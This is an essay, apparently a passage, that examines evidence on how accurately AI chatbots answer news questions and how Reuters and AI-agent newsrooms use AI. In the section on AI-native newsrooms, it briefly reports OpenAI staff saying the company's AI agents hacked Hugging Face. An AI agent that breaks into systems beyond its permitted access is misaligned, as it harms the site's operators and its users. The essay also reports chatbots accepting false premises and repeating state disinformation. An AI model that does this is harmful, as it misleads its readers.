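NPR, the American public radio network, ran its test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The first asked neutrally whether the event had happened. The second assumed the story was true, for instance by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

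In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and got 180 answers. NPR journalists compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact checks and found that the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. NPR named the products but not the model versions.

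NPR also found that chatbots left falsehoods entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them.

Google fairly objected that such questions are rare, and 180 answers about planted falsehoods cannot show the error rate for ordinary news. But the test covers a situation in which reporting matters a great deal. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

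Chatbots can repeat misinformation even after fact-checkers have published corrections. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on them. In September, Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

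Forum AI, a company that assesses AI models, reported the worst results of 2026 in May. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

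The 90 per cent figure combines errors of fact with judgements about fairness, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. The 36 per cent figure is more useful, but it depends heavily on how long the answers are. If a chatbot gets each claim right 97 per cent of the time, an answer with 15 claims has a 37 per cent chance of including a mistake. Newspapers also do badly by this standard. In a 2005 study of 14 American newspapers, Scott Maier asked people named in local stories to check them, and they found errors in 61 per cent.

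### Questions about the same day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed test of 2026 in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For 14 days in February, they collected new articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A model wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in the articles, such as the city where peace talks would resume. Six models with web search answered every question, and software marked the 12,600 answers against the articles.

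The researchers then changed one detail in some of the English questions to make their premise false. One asked what percentage the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had calculated, although the BBC had attributed the number to a different organisation. Four of the models answered 100 such questions each. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct when the question contained a false detail | Answers with at least one link |
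|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | not tested | 98.3 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 70 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 55 | 84.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 46 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 19 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | not tested | 86.2 |

The options made the test easier. On one day in April, the researchers ran the questions both ways, and accuracy fell from 87 per cent with the options to about 71 per cent without them. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had a small advantage because it wrote the questions. But a model could lose marks unfairly, for instance by giving a more exact number than the BBC's rounded one.

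GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. People often misremember the news, so questions with a false detail may resemble ordinary use. But the researchers designed these questions to mislead and tested only a few hundred answers, all in English. The 19 per cent therefore warns of one weakness and doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT's users got wrong answers. The companies have since replaced these models.

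Accuracy was 79 per cent in Hindi and 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. The models wrote good Hindi but often relied on English pages that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent, while English maritime sources gave 10 to 12 per cent. The models used the English figure. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

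#### Why the answers were wrong

Suzgun and colleagues had three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the systems tested, sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39 per cent of the errors, the system had found no adequate source. In another 33 per cent, it had found a page on the same subject with different details, as with the sailors. Misreading the right article was much rarer. In 139 errors, about 1 per cent of all answers, a model misread a source, attached a fact to the wrong person or organisation, or dropped a word such as "proposed".

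These results suggest that AI systems alter a report's editorial meaning, the problem Galloni's ban addresses, less often than they fail to find the report at all. But a multiple-choice test would miss many changes of tone and emphasis, which worry editors most.

Licensing could help with the more common problem, because an AI company with a direct Reuters feed has the right report minutes after publication and doesn't need to search the web for it. This is a better commercial argument for Galloni than the trust figures she used, although nobody has yet published a test comparing answers with and without a licensed feed.

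### The study by the EBU and the BBC

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the largest test in which journalists judged AI answers about news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and their journalists assessed about 3,000 of them.

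The journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common fault was sourcing, with serious problems in 31 per cent, while 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. When smaller faults are included, 81 per cent had a problem, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*.

Gemini made the average rate of significant problems much higher. EBU (2025) reported such problems in 76 per cent of Gemini's answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each of the four products supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had an average rate of about 35 per cent.

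Journalists can notice a missing qualification or a misleading summary that a multiple-choice test would not detect. But these journalists worked for organisations that want stricter rules for AI companies, and what counts as a "significant issue" is partly a matter of opinion. The 45 per cent figure is therefore not comparable with the error rates that Suzgun and colleagues measured. People who quote it as the share of AI answers that are false are wrong by a factor of at least two.

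In July 2026, the EBU was still using these figures in its campaign for stricter rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figures describe products more than a year old, and no comparable study has tested their successors.

### What has improved

The BBC's own results are the closest comparison over time. Its journalists found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers in the first round in December 2024, and in 37 per cent about six months later. In the later round, the share was about half for Gemini and a third for each of the other three assistants, according to the EBU and BBC.

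In tests with planted falsehoods, chatbots initially got worse. NewsGuard found in August 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Part of the increase came from chatbots no longer declining to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that they declined 31 per cent of prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the rate rose from 26 to 35 per cent. Mistral's rate, however, stayed at 37 per cent, according to Euronews (2025).

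NPR's results from July 2026 look better than those from NewsGuard's earlier audit, but that audit also included prompts in which analysts posed as people trying to produce disinformation, and NPR's test did not. The clearest progress is in finding facts. On an earlier benchmark of questions about recent news, the best systems scored about 60 per cent in 2022 and a little over 80 per cent in 2024. The top models in the BBC-based test scored about 95 per cent on fresher news, though the two sets of questions differ.

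### Who gets the credit

Suzgun and colleagues asked all the models they tested to name their sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers to the questions drawn from BBC articles, more than any other model. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never did.

The most likely reason is that the BBC blocks AI crawlers and some AI companies respect the block. GPT-5 still answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly, because it could find most of the facts on other sites. A publisher that blocks crawlers can therefore lose credit even though its news still appears in the answers. But the BBC was not always the first to report these facts, so some of the credit may have belonged to a news agency or a local newspaper.

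A linked page also may not support the answer. Gemini 3 Pro linked to sources least often but came third for accuracy, while GPT-5 linked almost every time and came fifth. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the linked sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were invented.

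An older test, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, looked only at credit. Researchers gave eight AI search tools passages from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and address. More than 60 per cent of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Some tools linked to syndicated copies, and Grok 3 often gave addresses that did not work. Even publishers with licensing deals did not reliably get correct citations. These tools are now outdated, but the result shows why a contract that promises attribution also needs a way to check it.

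### The trust figures in the lecture

Galloni told her Sydney audience that there is "abundant evidence" that AI-generated content is not accurate enough for users. She then cited trust figures of 37 per cent for news overall, 32 per cent for news reached through search, 22 per cent for news on social media and 20 per cent for AI answers.

radioinfo labelled the last three "American figures" in its summary of the speech, but those words are not in the transcript. The label is wrong. In Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), the figures for news overall, social media and AI answers are all averages across 48 countries and territories, with about 2,000 respondents in each. The summary describes trust in search answers as significantly higher than the last two, which fits Galloni's 32 per cent.

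The mistake matters because only 25 per cent of Americans trust the news overall. If the search figure were for the US, it would mean that Americans trust news found through search engines more than news overall, which would contradict the first step of Galloni's pattern.

With the right sample, her figures support a claim about belief. She concluded that "the further news travels from a human reporter, the less people believe it", and the averages do fall in that order. But distance from the reporter may not be the reason. The survey included people who have never used a chatbot for news, and users trust AI answers far more than non-users do. The Reuters Institute thinks media coverage of AI probably affects trust as well.

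These trust figures don't measure how accurate AI answers are, since people can distrust a correct answer and believe a false one. Only 6 per cent of people in Britain trust AI answers, less than a third of the global average, but that isn't evidence that ChatGPT makes more mistakes there. Trust in news fell from 40 to 37 per cent in a year, and Galloni would surely not accept that as proof that reporting had become less accurate. Her claim about accuracy needs evidence like that from the EBU and Suzgun and colleagues, which supports a milder version of it.

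### Whether AI produces half of online content

In the same passage, Galloni said that AI-generated content "by some measures" makes up more than half of everything online, but she named no source. The best-known figure that fits is from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the search-marketing firm Graphite. Graphite ran detection software on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, published between 2020 and May 2025. The share of new articles that the software classified as mostly AI-generated reached about half by late 2024.

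Graphite counted only new articles in one language, so its figure excludes videos, social media posts, shops and everything published earlier. Detection software also makes mistakes. Graphite gave every article equal weight, regardless of how many people read it. Many of the AI articles may have had few readers, because Graphite found that people had written most of the articles in Google's results.

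Another possible origin is *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, a 2024 paper by Brian Thompson and colleagues. It found that 57 per cent of the sentences in a large collection of translated web text existed in three or more languages, which suggested machine translation. Some news reports turned this into a claim that AI had generated 57 per cent of the web.

The share in newspapers is much lower. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 per cent of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated. All these figures describe published pages, so even if they are correct, they don't measure how accurately chatbots answer questions about the news.

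### Whether readers check the sources

In the Reuters Institute's survey, an average of 42 per cent of chatbot news users say they always or often click through to the source, ranging from 26 per cent in Denmark to 56 per cent in South Korea. Chatbot users are also more likely than search or social media users to say they click to verify a story.

Observed behaviour is less encouraging. In browsing data that Pew collected in March 2025, people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only about 1 per cent of visits to pages that showed one. People who read a summary at the top of a search page may be less curious than people who open a chatbot, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it.

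Links can affect readers who never open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral of MIT, describes a large experiment that varied how AI search results looked. Adding links made people trust the answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. False attribution is therefore worse for a publisher than no attribution, because readers may believe something it never reported when they see its name.

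### What errors do to the publisher named

Reeves (2026) uses a survey to argue that publishers' names help make AI answers believable, in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*. He runs a trade body for British online publishers, which wants AI companies to pay for that credibility. But his claim is consistent with Li and Aral's experiment, and it implies that attribution has commercial value beyond the few visits it brings.

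Readers may also blame the publisher when an AI answer is wrong. In a survey the BBC published alongside the EBU study, people who had seen errors in AI summaries of news held both the news provider and the AI developer responsible. Survey answers about blame are weaker evidence than changes in what people read or pay for, and no study has yet measured whether a publisher lost readers because a chatbot misquoted it.

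There is little sign of general damage so far. The Reuters Institute found that trust in the most widely used news brands was holding up better than trust in news overall. But most people still do not use chatbots for news, and such a survey could easily miss harm to a small publisher from one serious error.

Large publishers can sometimes get a product changed. After the BBC complained about the false alert, Apple suspended its summaries of news notifications in January 2025. A local newspaper would have had more trouble getting Apple's attention, and it might never have learned of the mistake.

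Galloni's right to demand corrections only partly protects Reuters. A newspaper that misquotes Reuters can print a correction where the same readers are likely to see it, but people who got a wrong answer from a chatbot are usually not told about the error.

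## How newsrooms use AI and which work it replaces

Reuters often publishes its first alert about a company announcement within six seconds, because AI scans the press release and suggests headlines for a journalist to approve. Galloni called AI a "force multiplier" but said it cannot do most original reporting. She is right about the reporting she described, such as photographing bodies in a makeshift morgue in Gaza under fire. But newsrooms also publish a lot of work that starts from a document or someone else's story, and AI can already do much of it.

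### From press release to published story

When a company announces that it has dismissed its chief executive, traders may react within seconds, so Reuters races Bloomberg and others to publish the news first. Gupta (2025) reports in *From lab to newsroom* that 250 to 300 Reuters journalists publish around 100,000 business alerts a month, or more than 300 each.

At Reuters, software first discards releases with no news value. A tool called Factgenie then scans each remaining release in under five seconds and suggests single-headline alerts. It highlights the passage behind each suggestion, according to ZenML, a software company that keeps a database of AI projects. A journalist compares the alert with the passage and decides whether to publish. Reuters aims to publish the key alerts within 30 seconds, and the first often goes out within six.

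If the scan takes most of its five seconds, the journalist has only a second or two to check and approve the first alert. That is enough time to confirm that the highlighted sentence says the chief executive has gone, but not to read the whole release, which may mention a fraud inquiry on its fourth page. The journalist is therefore more likely to stop a wrong headline than to notice a missing one, but can read on and send more alerts. In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Ramachandran, the agency's technology chief, acknowledges that Factgenie has made mistakes of news judgement.

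Galloni said Reuters can draft a story's first paragraph in under a minute and moments later have half a dozen translations and a package of pictures and video. More than 100 translators use a tool that improves machine translations in seven languages, and they decide whether a correction keeps the right tone. Another tool matches pictures and video to the story, and a journalist approves the selection.

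AI also writes the bullet points at the top of stories. Before the tool existed, 33 per cent of major Reuters stories had them, and now 94 per cent do. Early suggestions needed real editing. *AI solution development and evaluation for human in the loop writing tools* (Schulz, 2025) quotes a journalist who found the first two of three bullet points wrong or repetitive and used only the third as written. The developers changed their instructions to the model, and later comments were more favourable.

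AI may save time partly because editors check less. Gupta reports that when Thomson Reuters tried AI-written synopses in a project with experienced editors, junior editors worked faster, but senior editors took longer because they examined the AI's choices and reread the original text.

### Searching thousands of documents

In investigations, reporters mostly use AI to search material that would take too long to read. For a series on President Trump's retribution against his opponents, Reuters reporters used AI to build databases of thousands of media posts and to search speeches, orders and his appointees' writings for political motives. They documented at least 470 targets. The series won the Pulitzer Prize for national reporting, according to Poynter's *2026 Pulitzer Prize winners list* (2026).

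After Syrian president Bashar al-Assad fell from power, Reuters reporters photographed records from his security forces. Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) describes how Allison Martell, a Reuters journalist, built tools to translate, index and search the records. Galloni said that AI made 20,000 pages searchable and that the collection helped reveal a mass grave and the men behind it.

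Assad's military spent two years trucking thousands of bodies from one mass grave to a secret site in the desert, according to a Reuters investigation carried by RNZ (2025). The James Hutton Institute's *How the Hutton's Centre for Forensic Soil Science contributed* explains that the reporters first found the new site by talking to more than a dozen witnesses, including drivers, mechanics and diggers. They also used more than 500 satellite images to work out the size of the grave. AI made the documents usable, but only after people had reached them.

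Other newsrooms use AI in similar ways. A record eight winners and finalists for the 2026 Pulitzers disclosed using it, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. The Associated Press used AI to search tens of thousands of leaked documents on Chinese surveillance technology. The Minnesota Star Tribune used ChatGPT to translate an attacker's diary, written in imitation Cyrillic, and asked language experts to check the result.

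A reporter can check every page a search finds against the original, but will not see pages that the software misread and left out. AI searches are therefore much better at finding evidence of a crime than at showing that an archive contains none.

### Reuters' rules and what a check catches

Reuters has three main rules for AI. Its journalists are responsible for everything it publishes, whatever tools they used. It discloses AI's role when that role is "foundational or defining". It corrects errors quickly and openly, as it did before.

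Oversight has three levels. Editors, reporters and the people who build the tools are responsible for day-to-day quality. A review committee tracks experimental tools and checks them against the Trust Principles. A governance committee, which Galloni chairs, makes the final decision and can pause, change or scrap a tool.

Reuters was testing another company's software for adding keywords to pictures when the software labelled a SpaceX craft a missile. Farid reports that Reuters ran the test before offering the tool to clients. Without the test, a newspaper looking for a picture of a missile attack might have found one of a space launch. This mistake was easy to catch because anyone who looks at the picture can see it. To check whether a summary has left out the most important point, a reviewer has to read the whole document, which takes much of the time the tool was meant to save.

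The disclosure rule is vague because Galloni did not say whether AI plays a defining role when it suggests a headline and a journalist approves it unchanged. Reuters also has a commercial reason to read the rule narrowly. Jane Barrett, who works on AI strategy at the agency, notes in a Reuters report that people say they are less likely to trust material labelled as AI-produced. The governance committee would be easier to judge if Reuters published how often its AI tools make mistakes and which tools it has rejected.

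### Newsrooms run by AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps, such as searching, writing and checking, without a person directing each one. A database kept by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya lists about 30 news outlets built around such agents. Kahn (2026) interviewed the people behind five of them for the Reuters Institute in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises how the outlets divide the work.

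| Outlet | What it publishes | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWire, United States | Technology news | The founder sets the standards, puts his name on every story and chooses some subjects |
| Redazione Zero, Italy | General news, except crime and courts | The publisher sets the rules and decides on corrections afterwards |
| Moj Kraj, Croatia | Local news for more than 124 places | The developer runs a scoring system that rejects most drafts |
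| Tucson Daily Brief, United States | Local news | The founder edits important stories, while routine items go out automatically |
| Journal Métro, Canada | Local news in Montreal | The editor-in-chief, its only human employee, checks every draft |

RuntimeWire's best-known story shows where such outlets get their facts. In August 2026, OpenAI staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the company's own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody there, but according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, its founder, Ryan Merket, noticed a code in a conference photograph that OpenAI's president had posted online. The code led to live captions of the talk. Merket decided the disclosure was news and gave the text to his AI agents, which checked it against official material and earlier records. RuntimeWire published about six minutes later, three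 hours before Wired.

This was a real scoop, but the agents depended on OpenAI choosing to speak publicly and Merket choosing to look. It is still a warning for Reuters, which also makes money by being first with public announcements, because a one-person outlet can now compete for some of that news.

Redazione Zero relies less on people. Each morning, two agents using models from different companies gather news separately. Other agents choose and write the stories, and AI checkers can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, does not read the stories before they go out. He has banned crime and court reporting and medical advice, where a mistake could ruin a reputation or injure someone. The site therefore avoids some of the work that most requires careful reporters.

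Redazione Zero has published four corrections, one of them about a misinterpreted fact-check. That count is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a site with few attentive readers may receive few complaints. Abu-Fadel points out that the Reuters Institute did not audit any of the outlets.

### What AI can do in each part of reporting

AI is good at finding news in published documents. Digiday reports that a Reuters journalist created a program that searches new US government data and press releases three times a day and emails reporters about anything unusual. The Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025* (2025) reports that Djinn, a Norwegian tool, cut the time journalists spent searching public documents from two hours a day to ten minutes. But Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi, who reports on rural Nigeria, told the Reuters Institute conference that AI cannot supply data that nobody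 has collected.

AI can also do only part of the work of verification. Software can compare a claim with thousands of documents, and the New York Times used GPT-5 to check its reporters' classification of court cases about cryptocurrency. But if every document contains the same official lie, comparing them won't expose it, and someone has to find a witness or another kind of evidence.

AI can also interview people who are willing to talk. In December 2025, Anthropic used its Claude model to interview 1,250 professionals about their work. They had little to lose by answering, unlike the reluctant source in Galloni's example, who has evidence of corporate wrongdoing and may lose a job or face a lawsuit for talking. That source has to decide whether to trust the reporter, which may take months of meetings.

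Witnessing events is the clearest case for Galloni's argument, but AI can do part of even this work when there is a recording. Tucson Daily Brief uses what its founder, Nicholas De Leon, calls a "live AI reporter" to draft stories about town halls. He says the drafts are about 90 per cent ready, and he edits and checks all of them. AI can't cover most missile strikes or a private threat to a councillor this way, because nobody will supply a suitable recording.

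People at Reuters disagree somewhat about how well AI judges importance. Chris Peters, an editor on its alerts team, said in 2025 that Factgenie could simplify a central bank statement more effectively than any human. Galloni said AI would probably miss the significance of a "dove", a central banker who usually favours low interest rates, suddenly sounding ready to raise them. Recognising such a surprise is harder than simplifying a statement, but a model that also received the banker's earlier speeches could probably notice the change. Her example may therefore describe a limit of fast tools more than a lasting limit of AI.

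Writing is the easiest part of journalism to hand over to AI. Sun Media reports that Lily Hay Newman of Wired found some RuntimeWire stories flat and short of context. But a trader who wants to know whether a chief executive has resigned does not need elegant prose. RuntimeWire's articles still had more than 118,000 reads in a month.

Galloni's claim therefore holds for reporting that depends on being somewhere or winning someone's trust, but much of what newspapers print is not that kind of reporting. A 2008 Cardiff University study of British national newspapers found that 60 per cent of articles came wholly or mainly from press releases or news agencies, and only 12 per cent contained no such material. The study is old, but Charlie Beckett, who runs a journalism and AI project at the London School of Economics, makes a similar point about newsrooms today. In The AI and Journalism Q&A's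 *Director of Polis and JournalismAI at LSE Professor Charlie Beckett* (2026), he says that AI will help investigative reporters but can replace much routine rewriting.

### Journalists' jobs

A publisher may cut jobs because AI now does the work, because AI answers have taken its readers, or because print and advertising income keeps falling. Falling income had already led to heavy job losses before ChatGPT existed. The Pew Research Center found that newsroom employment at American newspapers fell by 57 per cent between 2008 and 2020, from about 71,000 to 31,000.

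Recent announcements of job cuts often combine several causes. Business Insider cut about 21 per cent of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, blamed sharp falls in traffic while also saying the company was going "all-in on AI". The Washington Post cut about a third of its staff in February 2026, after years of losses and a steep fall in visits from search. AI answers may have contributed to that fall, but losing visits is different from having software do reporters' work.

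The most direct accusation that AI is replacing workers comes from France, where a journalists' union in October 2026 condemned what it described as 400 job cuts "in favour of AI" at the regional newspaper group EBRA, according to a franceinfo headline listed in *Inside the Rise of “AI-Native” Newsrooms Run by Autonomous Agents* (White, 2026). French regional newspapers had been losing print sales for years, so EBRA might have cut some of those jobs anyway.

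Zhao and Berman found steady newsroom hiring, which gives less cause for alarm, but their data come from before agents could run a news site. They also compared newsroom jobs only with other jobs at publishers, so they would have missed a fall in both.

In a Reuters Institute survey of 1,004 British journalists in late 2024, 62 per cent saw AI as a large threat to journalism and 15 per cent saw it as a large opportunity. More than half already used it at work every week. Unions at the New York Times, ProPublica and the newspaper group McClatchy have since raised formal concerns about AI, according to Aspen Digital. These fears are poor evidence of how many journalists will lose their jobs.

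Junior staff probably have the most to lose. They do much of the routine work that AI can take over, and by doing it they learn to notice what a press release leaves out and when a number looks wrong. Gupta reports that Factgenie helped junior Reuters journalists more than senior ones, because it let them work faster and meet the agency's standards more easily. An editor could use the tool to train beginners sooner or to hire fewer of them. Reuters chose ten senior journalists for the first live test of Factgenie. If newsrooms stop training juniors, they will eventually run short of experienced people who can check the software.

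### When news becomes cheaper to produce

Reporters would still have to compete with cheap rewritten news even if AI companies paid every publisher for its work. Daily News, a company launched in October 2026, lets anyone apply to run a local paper that AI fills with articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* counts 45 papers so far, 11 of them without a local editor. Most of the facts in the articles come from public meeting transcripts and government documents.

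An editor pays the company at least $299 a month, plus half of any further subscription revenue. If subscriptions cost $5 a month, 60 subscribers would cover the minimum. A conventional paper that pays a reporter $5,000 a month would need 1,000 subscribers at that price to cover that salary alone. An automated paper could therefore survive in a town that lost its newspaper years ago, and residents would at least learn what their council decided. But in a town that still has a reporter, it could take so many subscribers from the existing paper that the paper could no longer afford the reporter.

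An automated paper would keep publishing after its reporter left, so readers might not notice what they had lost. It could report from the meeting transcript that the council approved a building contract, but it would be much less likely to discover that the builder was the mayor's cousin. Omar Billawala, who runs three Daily News papers around San Francisco, told Columbia Journalism Review that it is hard to be objective "at a distance".

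Lower costs can also pay for coverage that nobody provided before. Reuters launched AI-written summaries of company results in July 2025 and has since added more than 3,600 companies, according to Ramachandran. Finextra's *Reuters and LSEG launch AI-driven earnings intelligence feed* reports that Reuters plans to reach 10,000 within three years, with a journalist reviewing every summary. If each of those 10,000 companies reported four times a year and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time journalists. Writing all 40,000 summaries by hand would take far more people, so without AI Reuters would probably never have covered most of these companies.

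The Associated Press had a similar experience with much simpler software in 2014. It went from about 300 company earnings stories a quarter to more than 3,000, and said that nobody lost a job because of the change. Whether savings from AI lead to more original reporting depends on the owner. Beckett hopes that people who now rewrite press releases will get time for better journalism, but he was describing "an ideal newsroom". A publisher whose income is falling may keep the money instead.
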